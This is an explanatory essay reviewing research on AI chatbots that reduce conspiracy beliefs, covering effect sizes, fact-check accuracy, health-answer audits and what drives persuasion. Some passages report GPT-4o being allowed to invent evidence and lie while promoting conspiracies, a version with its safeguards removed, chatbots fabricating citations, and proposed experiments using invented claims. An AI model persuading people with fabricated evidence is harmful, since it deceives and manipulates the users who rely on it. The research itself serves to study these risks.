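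Some of these beliefs may have been weakly held. In Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the public health researcher John Kerr pointed to a study that followed Australians and New Zealanders over seven months and found that some people move in and out of conspiracy beliefs. Someone who would soon have doubted a theory anyway may be easy to persuade. Comparison with the control group shows that this drift did not cause the effect, but it does not show that the people who changed their minds had been firmly convinced.

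The best available evidence against this objection is the ratings of importance. They support the limited claim that people who describe a theory as central to how they see the world become somewhat less sure of it, at least if they are the kind of people who take surveys.

The researchers think it unlikely that many of the most entrenched believers would agree to the conversation. Robbie Sutton, who studies conspiracy theories at the University of Kent, told Axios that debunking chatbots would inevitably become the subject of new conspiracy theories, which would scare such people away. The experiments measured the effect only on people who had agreed to take part, so they cannot show how many others would refuse.

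### Replications and a public website

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. This is the most useful outside support for the finding, because errors in the original data files would not affect new experiments. Retraction Watch gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so its report is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. Nyhan also said the episode showed why journals should rerun the analysis from the data and code before accepting a paper.

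A preregistered experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, adds support. Preregistration means publishing the research plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined data from visitors to the public DebunkBot website, most of whom had probably heard of it through news coverage. More than 30,000 people visited, but the vast majority left without finishing a conversation. Of those who finished and allowed the use of their data, 61 per cent became less certain of their theory, 23 per cent did not change and 17 per cent became more certain.

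The visitors were far from representative of the US population. Sixty-eight per cent leaned Democratic, 89 per cent were white, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Some were clearly joking. Dollman also included people who rated their theory below 50, whom the original studies excluded. Six per cent of visitors rated their theory at 0 both times and so had no belief to lose. Without them, the share who became less certain rises to about 65 per cent.

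There was no control group, so these figures cannot show how much of the change the chatbot caused, but they do show the range of responses. Roughly one visitor in six became more certain, and 9 per cent stayed at 100 throughout. Some of the increases may come from people who were joking or who started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall. Still, average belief can fall while some people become more certain. The causal forest in the 2024 paper does not rule this out, because it found only that belief fell on average within every subgroup.

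### Whether participants were being polite

Perhaps participants did not change their minds and only gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Psychologists call this a demand effect. The control group does not rule this out, because only the debunking group read arguments against their theory. They could easily guess the study's purpose when the same rating scale appeared again.

The two-month follow-up is some evidence, though not decisive, that participants were not just reporting lower belief to be polite. The urge to agree should be strongest just after a friendly conversation and then fade, but the change in belief did not fade. However, the same researchers ran the follow-up and asked about the same sentence, so participants who remembered the conversation could again have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

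True conspiracies provide a sharper test of whether participants were only trying to please the researchers. Semafor reported that the conversations did not reduce belief in real plots such as MK Ultra and Operation Northwoods, an American plan to stage terrorist attacks and use them to win support for a war against Cuba. Someone who rejected conspiracy theories only to please the researchers would have had no obvious reason to keep endorsing the true ones, so participants seem to have told true theories from false ones.

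A few participants had named a true conspiracy as their focal theory, so GPT-4 Turbo argued against something that had really happened. If people were simply going along with the model, these participants' belief should have fallen too. It rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but there were only about 26 such participants and the interval ran from −39 to 52 (original figures). That is too few people to tell whether participants were simply going along with the model.

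The results on trust could reflect either real persuasion or a wish to please the researchers. People who trust institutions may be more open to evidence from an apparently neutral source, or more eager to cooperate with university researchers. The changes in intended behaviour don't settle the question either, because participants could also adjust those answers out of politeness.

A better test would measure something participants did not connect with the study, such as whether they kept sharing posts about the theory. Study 2 tried to measure behaviour with a petition, but the attempt failed. Politeness may therefore account for some of the 12 to 17 points. It is unlikely to account for all of them, given how long the change lasted and the results for true conspiracies.

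### If the needs remain

Sutton and others had argued in their 2017 review that conspiracy theories meet psychological needs. If they do, those needs should remain after a debunking conversation, which does not restore a lost job or a sense of control. Costello and colleagues concluded that their findings "call into question" theories in which needs are the main cause of conspiracy belief. Toribio-Florez disagreed in his comments to Science Media Centre Spain. According to these theories, meeting people's needs may help prevent or reduce conspiracy beliefs, and persuading people with evidence does not disprove this.

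If an unmet need sustained the belief, people should return to their theory once the argument was no longer fresh, or adopt another that met the same need. But over the next two months, belief in the theory they had discussed did not recover, and belief in the fifteen well-known theories fell.

This is reasonable evidence against a strong version of the needs account, in which facts can hardly move a believer, but much weaker evidence against the milder claim that needs make some people more likely to take up conspiracy theories. Participants could also have replaced the old theory with one that was not on the list, or taken up a new one after the two months ended. The researchers reported no measure of how secure or in control participants felt before and after the conversation, so we can't tell whether people who gave up a theory still had the need it had met.

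## How accurate the AI's claims were

GPT-4 Turbo wrote its replies while participants waited, so nobody could check them first. Costello and colleagues later hired a professional fact-checker to rate all 128 claims in example conversations they had chosen to represent 11 major groups of conspiracy theories. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias in any of them (original figures).

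The correction to the paper's screening and data is unlikely to affect these ratings, but Costello and colleagues did not include the ratings in the corrected archive.

This is a very good result for a model that could not search the web and was not told to be accurate. How far it applies to the other conversations depends on the sample.

### What 128 claims can show

Suppose that each claim has the same probability *p* of being false, independently of the others. The chance of finding no false claims among 128 is then (1 − *p*)¹²⁸. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is

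1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 0.023

and smaller for any higher *p*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the false rate is therefore about 2.3 per cent. If the misleading claim counts as a failure too, the upper bound on the share of claims that are not true is about 3.7 per cent.

Even if only 2.3 per cent of the AI's claims were false, many participants would encounter one. If the researchers took one conversation from each of the 11 groups, conversations contained about 12 claims each, so roughly one in four would include at least one false claim.

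Claims from the same conversation are not really independent. A model that misunderstands how the Twin Towers fell may make several false claims that follow from the same mistake, while a model that knows the subject well may get everything right. Twelve claims about one theory therefore reveal less about the model than twelve claims about twelve theories. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

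effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of claims, *m* is the number per conversation, and *ρ* measures how far claims in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. If *ρ* were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the 128 claims would be equivalent to about 41 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to 7 per cent. If every conversation were either entirely true or false, *ρ* would be 1, the sample would be equivalent to only 11 independent claims, and the bound would be 24 per cent. That extreme is unrealistic, but the bound of 2.3 per cent is the most favourable reading of the data.

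The calculation also assumes a random sample, but the researchers picked conversations to represent the major groups of theories. About 29 per cent of the theories in the study fitted no group (original figure), so the fact-check seems to have left them out. The model probably had less information to draw on for these unusual theories. For classic conspiracy theories, Rand said in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, "there's a lot of debunking information around".

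With only one fact-checker, we also can't tell how often another would have disagreed, especially about what counts as misleading. If the fact-checker noticed only four in five false claims, the upper bound would be 2.9 per cent instead of 2.3, even if the claims were independent.

Costello and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo invented only 2.5 per cent of its claims when summarising a text. That is weaker support, because a model summarising a text does not need to recall the facts.

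The fact-check is good evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the information was "largely accurate", at least for well-known theories. But it covered too few claims to distinguish a model that makes one false claim in a thousand from one that makes one in fifty.

### Fact-checking by machine

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers have started to use language models for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, checked 95,705 claims this way, about 750 times as many as in 2024. The claims came from three experiments in which GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about.

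GPT-4 separated the factual statements in each reply from opinion and rhetoric, then split them into single claims. A passage about September 11, for example, might yield one claim about the melting point of steel and another about how fast the buildings collapsed. The researchers then gave each claim separately to Sonar Pro, a Perplexity model that can search the web. It scored the claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true) and gave a short explanation with sources. The researchers averaged the scores in each conversation to measure its accuracy.

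When the standard version of GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, its claims scored an average of 89 out of 100 for accuracy. This score is not directly comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's 99.2 per cent, which is the share of claims that a human fact-checker rated "true". If every GPT-4o claim scored 89, a fact-checker might rate them all true. But the average would also be 89 if 89 per cent of the claims scored 100 and the other 11 per cent were completely false and scored 0.

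Subtracting the average score from 100 does not give the share of false claims. The researchers treated scores below 40 as low. With an average of 89, anywhere from none to about 18 per cent of the claims could have scored low. The upper figure assumes that the low claims scored just under 40 and all the others scored 100. In another experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o from which the research organisation FAR.AI had removed nearly all safeguards. Its debunking claims averaged 79, but only 10 per cent of them scored below 40.

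The instructions also differed. The researchers did not mention truth to GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, but in these two later experiments they explicitly allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and lie. When they instead told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its debunking claims averaged 91.

A minimum score of 90 from Sonar Pro is not the same standard as 90 per cent true claims from a human fact-checker. Researchers have to score all the competing set-ups in the same way to find out how much a given accuracy standard reduces persuasion.

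Costello and colleagues rely on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) for evidence that the automated scores are sound. Lin and colleagues introduced the scoring method and found that it agreed closely with human fact-checkers. But their conversations were about political candidates, so the method may agree less well with people on claims about conspiracies.

High agreement can also hide a rater's failure to catch false claims. If 95 of 100 claims are true, a rater that calls everything true will agree with a perfect fact-checker 95 per cent of the time but miss all five false claims. A useful test therefore has to report the rater's accuracy on false claims separately.

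Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 scientific hypotheses. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, according to HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), but The News International's *Can you trust AI with Science?* reports that it correctly labelled only 16.4 per cent of the false ones. Both figures can be correct only if most of the hypotheses were true. ChatGPT was also inconsistent. The researchers asked it each question ten times, and in several cases it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

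Sonar Pro looks up each claim, so it should do better than this on well-documented facts. Its mistakes also matter less when researchers compare set-ups, provided it makes similar mistakes on all of them. But a web search about a famous conspiracy theory turns up many pages that debunk it. Sonar Pro might therefore score a true claim too low if it seems to support the theory, which would make conversations that promote conspiracy theories look less accurate than they are.

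### Arguing against real conspiracies

GPT-4 Turbo was nearly always arguing for a true conclusion, which made it easier to be accurate. The exceptions were conversations with the few participants who had named a real conspiracy.

To find these cases in Study 2, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate the plausibility of each theory on a five-point scale. It put 1.2 per cent of them in the most plausible category. The researchers read these and concluded that all described real events. They included MK Ultra, the surveillance network ECHELON, and the Gulf of Tonkin incident, which the American government used to justify escalating the Vietnam War.

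Belief rose by 6.5 points among these participants, with an interval from −39 to 52. This estimate is based on fewer than 20 people, not about 26, because the test covered only Study 2. The interval includes a 12-point fall, which was the average effect in that study. The model may therefore have reduced true beliefs as much as false ones, or it may have strengthened true beliefs considerably.

The researchers also report that the effect for real conspiracies differed significantly from the effect for the others, by 20.6 points (interval 8.0 to 33.1). That interval looks too narrow. The difference between two separate estimates is normally at least as uncertain as the less certain estimate, but the interval for the difference is only 25 points wide, while the interval for real conspiracies alone is 92 points wide. The researchers probably used a single estimate of how much people's ratings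 vary for both groups, based mostly on the many participants with false theories.

The results for the less plausible theories are slightly better evidence. Belief fell by 5.5 points (interval −14.4 to 3.6) in the second most plausible category, which mixed true statements with harmless conspiracies, and by 16.3 points (interval −21.2 to −11.4) in the least plausible category. These original figures suggest that the conversations had less effect on plausible beliefs, but the first interval still includes a fall of 12 points.

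GPT-4 Turbo also both argued against the theories and judged which ones were plausible, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. If it had wrongly judged a real conspiracy implausible, that theory would have counted as false. The test therefore misses cases where the model is wrong and may talk people out of a correct belief. The belief ratings also do not show whether the model invented evidence against MK Ultra or admitted that it had happened.

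Study 1's questionnaire also included three real conspiracies: MK Ultra, Operation Northwoods and one involving the tobacco industry. To measure how well people distinguished real conspiracies from false ones, the researchers subtracted each person's belief in the false theories from their belief in the real ones. After the conversation, this gap was 1.5 points wider in the debunking group than in the control group, with an interval from −0.04 to 2.95 (original figures).

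That increase is surprisingly small. Belief in the false theories had fallen by about 4.7 points relative to the control group, so the gap should have widened by about that much if belief in the real conspiracies had stayed the same. By this rough arithmetic, belief in the real ones fell by about 3 points, which is hard to reconcile with Semafor's report that it did not fall. The two analyses used different statistical models and may have used slightly different sets of questions, so the discrepancy is only weak evidence of a fall. If belief in the real conspiracies did fall, participants may have become more sceptical of conspiracy theories in general and only slightly better at telling true ones from false.

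### What claim-level accuracy misses

The Science Media Centre told journalists that a sample of the AI's arguments had been "found to be 99% true". But the fact-checker had rated claims, not arguments, and an argument can mislead even if every claim in it is true.

True statements can mislead by omission. Rand's fact that steel weakens at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit helps explain the collapse of the Twin Towers only if the fires were hot enough. A reply that gave this fact without the temperature of the fires would be just as accurate, claim by claim, even if the fires had been far cooler.

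Emphasis has a similar effect. A reply about a vaccine could describe its rare side effects in five paragraphs and its benefits in half a sentence. A reader might conclude that the vaccine does more harm than good, even though each statement was correct.

Claim-level ratings are also a poor measure of whether a model is as confident as it should be. In the Miami conversation, GPT-4 Turbo said that the video might show a costume. A fact-checker could hardly call that false, but it matters a lot whether the participant takes it as a possibility or as the probable explanation. Researchers quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described this problem in medical diagnosis, saying that clinicians keep several possibilities open but language models "collapse prematurely into single answers". Every statement in such an answer may be true of the disease it names, even if the patient doesn't have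 that disease.

Averages also give every claim the same weight. Suppose a reply contains three true background facts and one false claim on which the whole argument depends. Its accuracy is 75 per cent. Adding six more true background facts raises this to 90 per cent without improving the argument. The score therefore also depends on how researchers divide text into claims. The automated method found about 40 claims per conversation in 2026, compared with about 12 in the 2024 fact-check, again assuming one conversation per group. Some of that difference must come from longer conversations, since participants could send up to ten messages instead of three, but some may come from splitting sentences more finely.

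Accuracy matters most when the model argues for something false. Costello and colleagues found that most of GPT-4o's claims were accurate even when it promoted conspiracy theories.

### Half of health answers "problematic"

Experts can get around some of these limits by judging an answer as a whole. Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and his colleagues did this in an audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026, with much worse results. In February 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each. The questions were split evenly among cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts on each topic rated the answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that the experts judged 49.6 per cent of the 250 answers problematic, including 30 per cent that were somewhat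 problematic and 19.6 per cent that were highly problematic.

The headline *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* overstates this, because an answer can be somewhat problematic without being wrong. According to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, many answers hedged in ways that created a false balance between scientific and unscientific positions. A check of individual claims could easily miss this false balance, since it may be true that some people favour an alternative treatment. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the experts also scored completeness, so they could mark an answer down for what it left out.

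The audit also counted answers, whereas the 2024 fact-check counted claims. Suppose that an answer contains 12 claims, that each is false with probability *q*, and that one false claim is enough to make the answer problematic. The share of problematic answers is then

1 − (1 − *q*)¹²

A *q* of only about 5.5 per cent is enough to reach 49.6 per cent. A chatbot could therefore make true claims 94 per cent of the time and still give a problematic answer to half the questions. This explains much of the apparent gap between the two studies, but probably not all of it, because 5.5 per cent is more than twice the 2.3 per cent upper bound from the fact-check.

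The questions probably account for some of the rest. The audit's abstract, which Patient Safety Learning (2026) reproduces, describes prompts "designed to strain models toward misinformation or contraindicated advice". An invented example is "Which alternative therapies work better than chemotherapy?", which assumes that some do. Participants in the 2024 debunking experiments also offered the model false claims, but the system prompt instructed it to argue against them, which nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

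The topics differed too. Decades of published rebuttals exist for theories about the moon landing or the Kennedy assassination, but not for every claim about diets or training methods. The audit's results fit this explanation, since the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, which have large bodies of research, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) adds that the chatbots draw on social media and question-and-answer forums, and usually have access to only the 30 to 50 per cent of published studies that are free to read.

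One of the audited models was also old. PsyPost lists the version of ChatGPT as 3.5, which dates from November 2022 and is less capable than GPT-4 Turbo. The model's age cannot be the main explanation, because the other four chatbots used models from the second half of 2024 and answer quality did not differ significantly between the five.

Other studies of medical answers have found lower accuracy. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites work by Draelos and colleagues, who put patients' requests for medical advice to four chatbots. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6 per cent for Claude to 43.2 per cent for Llama. The rosacea study found that newer models still invent references. Between 18 and 50 per cent of those ChatGPT-5.2 supplied did not exist. Fact-checkers who rate only the medical claims would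 miss this, because a claim can be true even if the article cited for it does not exist.

*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested more recent models on questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors in 11 answers each, but with so few answers, the true error rate for each could plausibly be as high as 24 per cent.

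## Whether evidence or rapport changed people's minds

GPT-4 Turbo's claims in the 2024 conversations were mostly true, but that does not show that those claims changed people's minds. Other features of its replies might have persuaded people. The fact about steel in its reply on the September 11 attacks, for example, also answered that participant's own argument. The model was generally polite and tended to sympathise with people's doubts before disputing them. Because it was a machine, it may have seemed impartial. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words, which might impress or tire a reader whatever they contained.

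The fall in belief could have come from the facts, the tailoring of arguments to each person, rapport, the AI's apparent neutrality or the length of the conversation. If politeness caused it, a polite model should persuade just as well with false claims, or with none. The truth of the evidence might also matter if evidence caused the fall, but that would need separate proof.

### What the model did in 2024

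Costello and colleagues first looked for an answer in the transcripts. They asked GPT-4 Turbo ten times which strategies it would use to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, and chose eleven of those it named most often. These included building rapport, telling stories, pointing out logical fallacies and addressing psychological needs. They then had the model read each conversation and rate how heavily the AI debunker had used each strategy, from not at all to extensively.

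By this coding, the debunker used evidence-based alternative explanations extensively in 83 per cent of conversations and encouraged critical thinking at least moderately in 99 per cent. In most conversations it used common ground and expressions of understanding only moderately. It used emotional and psychological strategies even less often (original figures).

The researchers did not systematically check the ratings against human judgment, and they warned that the results may not be valid. GPT-4 Turbo drew up the strategies, held the conversations and rated them. The categories were also so loose that a rater could easily have counted the unproven explanations in the Miami conversation as "evidence-based".

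Even perfect coding of the conversations would show only which strategies the model used, not which ones changed people's minds. Almost every conversation encouraged critical thinking, so there were few conversations without it to compare. Where a strategy did vary, the participant may have caused the variation. For example, the model might give more evidence to people who ask for it, and those people might be more willing to change their minds. Belief would then fall further in conversations with more evidence, even if the evidence had no effect. The bias could also run the other way if stubborn participants keep objecting and so draw out more evidence. To find out which strategy matters, researchers have to vary the model's instructions and randomly assign participants to each version.

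### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand randomly assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the debunking conversation with GPT-4. Costello (2025) explained on social media that each version removed one possible explanation of the effect. The preprint's abstract singles out five of them.

| What the researchers changed | Explanation tested | Did belief still fall? |
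|---|---|---|
| Told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds | Apparent neutrality | Yes |
| Asked participants to debate the AI and try to win | A cooperative mood | Yes |
| Told the AI to give accurate information without otherwise trying to persuade | Persuasive technique | Yes |
| Made the AI's messages much shorter | Sheer length | Yes |
| Told the AI to persuade without presenting counterevidence | Facts and evidence | No |

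Belief also fell in the other three arms. A model that gave facts without trying to persuade lowered belief, but a model that tried to persuade without facts did not. If rapport or rhetorical skill had caused the effect, the results should have been reversed.

Rand had described similar results to Nieman Lab in 2024, before the preprint came out. He said the model worked "just as well" when the researchers told it to skip the rapport-building and just present the facts. He guessed that outright rudeness would work less well, although he also mentioned studies in which tone made little difference to how well corrections worked.

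The abstract gives no effect sizes or confidence intervals for individual arms, but the size of the groups limits their precision. An even split would put at most about 160 people in each arm. If their ratings varied as much as those in Study 1 of 2024, the confidence interval for the difference between two arms would extend roughly 4.5 points either way. The arm without evidence could therefore have reduced belief by a few points, perhaps because any conversation about a belief prompts reflection. An arm that still worked could likewise have lost a few points of its effect without the experiment detecting it. The experiment supports the conclusion that evidence caused most of the effect, but it does not show that rapport and length contributed nothing.

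The experiment provides less evidence on how much tailoring, or answering a person's own reasons, matters, because none of its five arms kept the facts while making them generic. Costello has reported a partial test with 1,124 parents who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. A personalised conversation with an AI was about twice as effective at raising their intention to vaccinate as an information-packed brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The brochure was factual but generic, which fits the tailoring explanation. However, a brochure also cannot answer questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tailoring.

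*Just the facts* seems not to have been published in a journal yet. Carnegie Mellon University, where Costello works, still called it a preprint when announcing a prize for the 2024 paper, before a ceremony in February 2026.

### What participants said, and what mediation adds

Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. According to Costello, those who were not persuaded said they were sceptical of AI, suspected it was biased, or did not find the evidence good enough.

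Persuaded participants' explanations are weak evidence, because people often don't know why they changed their minds. Someone who agreed because the model flattered them might sincerely credit its logic, which is also the more respectable reason to give. Participants who weren't persuaded had less reason to praise the AI, and some of them commented on the source rather than the argument, so the source seems to have mattered at least to them.

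The researchers also rated the model's tactics in each arm and found that reasoning-based tactics were the only significant mediator of belief change. A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect. In the simplest version of the calculation,

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

where *a* is how much the researchers' change to the conversation altered the use of a tactic, and *b* is how much belief differed with the use of that tactic among people in the same arm. Random assignment protects *a* from bias, but not *b*. Within an arm, the model may still have reasoned more with people who were already open to reasoning. The analysis therefore suffers from part of the problem that affected the 2024 coding, and the comparison between arms remains the stronger evidence.

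People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own views, also changed their minds more. This fits the idea that they were weighing arguments, although they may differ from others in many ways.

### Conversations with little evidence to offer

Another experiment complicates the claim that facts are essential. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with an AI lowered such beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with people who discussed an unrelated topic or read a fact sheet.

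Few facts were available so soon after the shooting. Costello wrote that the model instead promoted caution and critical thinking, which were "fundamentally different persuasive strategies" from those in the earlier studies. Belief still fell, unlike in the fact-free arm of *Just the facts*.

The two results can be reconciled. A theory that is a few days old is probably easier to give up than one held for years. "Nobody knows yet" is a good reason for doubt just after a shooting, but a poor answer to someone who has studied the Kennedy assassination for decades and asks about the second gunman. In *Just the facts*, the instruction not to use counterevidence may have made the model seem evasive when participants raised specific points, which could have cancelled out a small benefit from the rest of the conversation. On this reading, people respond to good reasons for doubt, which for established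 theories are mostly facts.

Empathy may do more to change other kinds of attitude. Costello has also reported an experiment in which an AI used "deep canvassing", a long, empathetic form of persuasion that human canvassers use to reduce prejudice. Prejudice against undocumented immigrants fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and 30 to 40 per cent of the change in attitudes remained five weeks later. Correcting factual errors may matter less here because these attitudes are feelings about a group of people rather than claims about what happened.

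### The same AI, presented as an expert

Telling participants that the AI's goal was to change their minds did not remove the effect, but they still knew they were talking to a machine. People may think a machine has no political side, or feel less embarrassed about admitting a mistake to one. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Esther Boissin and her colleagues tested whether this mattered by telling some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Everyone talked to GPT-4o for two rounds. The researchers had it write to some participants in a neutral style and to others in a more human one.

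Of the 955 participants, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory. The other 449 had not named one, so they discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs, a statistically significant difference (interval 2.75 to 7.48). But the researchers did not assign people to a type of belief at random, so the difference may reflect the people rather than the beliefs. The study also had no control group, so some of each fall may have happened without any argument.

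Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference. Judging by the precision of the other comparisons, the experiment rules out an average difference between the labels of more than about 4 points. The researchers also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It favoured a model without the label and the style by about 518,000 to 1. The other model had six extra terms for the label, the style and their combinations, so if the evidence were spread evenly over the six, it would be about 9 to 1 against each.

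In answers at the end of the study, 45 per cent of the people in the expert group described the expert as human, 21 per cent suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. The results were similar when the researchers left out those who had suspected an AI. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5 per cent, compared with 42.7), but the conclusion was the same when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief.

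A harder problem is that "expert" suggests both a human being and special knowledge. If people trusted humans less than machines but experts more than non-experts, the two effects could have cancelled out. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the result "does not mean that source effects never matter".

In a later experiment, it did matter whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had them discuss a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic. Some participants knew it was an AI. The researchers told others that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in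 training, and added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Relative to a control group, belief fell by 13.8 points with the human label and by 7.9 with the AI label, a difference of 5.9 (interval 2.6 to 9.2). The researchers had expected the AI label to work better.

The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and these may have been the most sceptical participants. By a rough calculation, if those 87 had not changed their beliefs at all, including them would shrink the difference from 5.9 points to less than 2. The exclusion cannot fully explain why the two experiments disagree, because Boissin and her colleagues found no difference even when they made a similar exclusion. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their health, and that attitudes to chatbots had become more negative by the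 time of their study.

They also found that participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of perceived neutrality was associated with a further 5.65-point fall in belief. This gives an indirect effect of 0.68 × 5.65, or about 3.8 points, roughly two thirds of the difference between the labels. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made them see the speaker as more neutral. There is a hint of this in the 2024 paper, where trust in AI rose by 0.45 standard deviations in the Lucid sample after the debunking conversation (original figure).

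These experiments had conflicting results on whether a human label helps, but neither found that the AI label made the conversations more persuasive. The AI's apparent neutrality is therefore a poor explanation of the 2024 result. Seeming biased may still make a model less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people rated a model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive after the stronger of two treatments that made it seem politically biased.

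### The central and peripheral routes

Costello and colleagues explain why the change in belief lasted using a theory that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. It describes a central and a peripheral route to persuasion. People take the central route, which means weighing the arguments, only if they care about the question and can follow the reasoning. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker is likeable or seems to be an expert. Most real persuasion involves both routes.

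An experiment can help tell the two routes apart by changing the arguments and the speaker separately. If people are on the central route, better arguments should persuade them more and a different speaker should make little difference, whereas the speaker should matter more on the peripheral route. *Just the facts* and the messenger experiment together fit the central route, since removing the evidence eliminated the effect and relabelling the speaker did not.

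The COVID-19 results fit the theory less well. It predicts that people will rely more on arguments when a subject matters to them personally, but the label made a difference even though COVID-19 probably did matter to these participants. Ballot and colleagues cite another theory, in which careful thinkers use information about the source as additional evidence. That would be reasonable, because someone who cannot check a claim has good grounds to ask who is making it.

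Facts can also persuade by the peripheral route. When a reply is full of dates, temperatures and technical terms, a reader who cannot assess them may still conclude that the writer is an expert. The messages in *Just the facts* were much shorter, so sheer volume is unlikely to have caused the effect, but a short reply with a precise figure can still sound authoritative.

### Factual content and true content

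When the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade without counterevidence, its replies lost their facts, and with them their detail, their appearance of expertise and their direct answers to the participant's points. Any of these losses could explain why the effect disappeared.

None of them depends on whether the facts were true. *Just the facts* varied whether the model offered evidence, not whether the evidence was accurate. It shows that specific claims about the world persuade participants when they bear on the participants' reasons, but not that true claims persuade better than false ones that look the same.

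In the Miami conversation, the model could only suggest that the figure in the photograph was someone the police had briefly detained. A model that lied could have invented a police report with a name, a time and an explanation for the lights. The report would have been hard to check during the conversation, and would have answered the participant's questions more directly than the honest reply did. But it might also have contradicted something the participant already knew, and made them suspicious of everything else the model said.

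An experiment needs at least three groups to separate the effect of truth from the effect of appearing factual. In the first, the model makes no factual claims. In the second, it makes accurate claims. In the third, it makes invented claims that match the accurate ones in number, length, detail, tone and relevance to the participant's reasons for belief. The three sets of results below are hypothetical and show how many points belief fell in each group.

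| Group | If truth helps | If only appearance matters | If truth is a handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factual claims | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate claims | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Matched invented claims | 5 | 12 | 16 |

The first two rows are the same in every column, so an experiment that compares only those two groups, as *Just the facts* in effect did, cannot distinguish the three possibilities. Only the last row shows whether requiring accuracy would reduce persuasion, and in the last column the requirement would reduce it by 4 points.

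The models in all three groups should also argue for the same conclusion. If the accurate model argues that the moon landing happened and the inaccurate one argues that it was staged, any difference could come from the conclusion rather than the evidence. The inaccurate model should therefore use invented evidence to argue that the landing happened. Costello and colleagues later had GPT-4o argue both for and against conspiracy theories, but this changed the conclusion and the available evidence together, so the study did not isolate the effect of accuracy.

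Matching the true and false claims would be difficult, because a model that is free to invent evidence will produce evidence that suits its argument better than the real evidence does. Researchers could start from accurate conversations and replace each key fact with a false one that raters find equally specific and plausible without knowing which is true. To test whether more convenient evidence is more persuasive, they could add a fourth group in which the model can invent any evidence.

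The result might also depend on whether people can check what they read, since they are fairly unlikely to discover a false claim during an eight-minute survey conversation. The researchers could let half of each group search the web. They could also ask everyone about the belief again two months later, when some would have come across information that contradicted the false claims. But they would have to tell participants which claims were false as soon as the session ended, which would spoil the two-month measurement for the people they had misled. An ethical experiment could therefore measure the immediate effect of false evidence much more easily than its lasting effect.

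## Which beliefs the method changes less

Pennycook suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024) that debunking conversations could shift any belief "not based in good evidence". But most theories in the 2024 experiments were old, and GPT-4 Turbo's training data included decades of rebuttals. The Star's *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their* (2024) reports that the psychologists Bence Bago and Jean-Francois Bonnefon asked whether the method would work on a theory so new that few facts exist. Later experiments tested this, as well as beliefs tied to prejudice and party politics.

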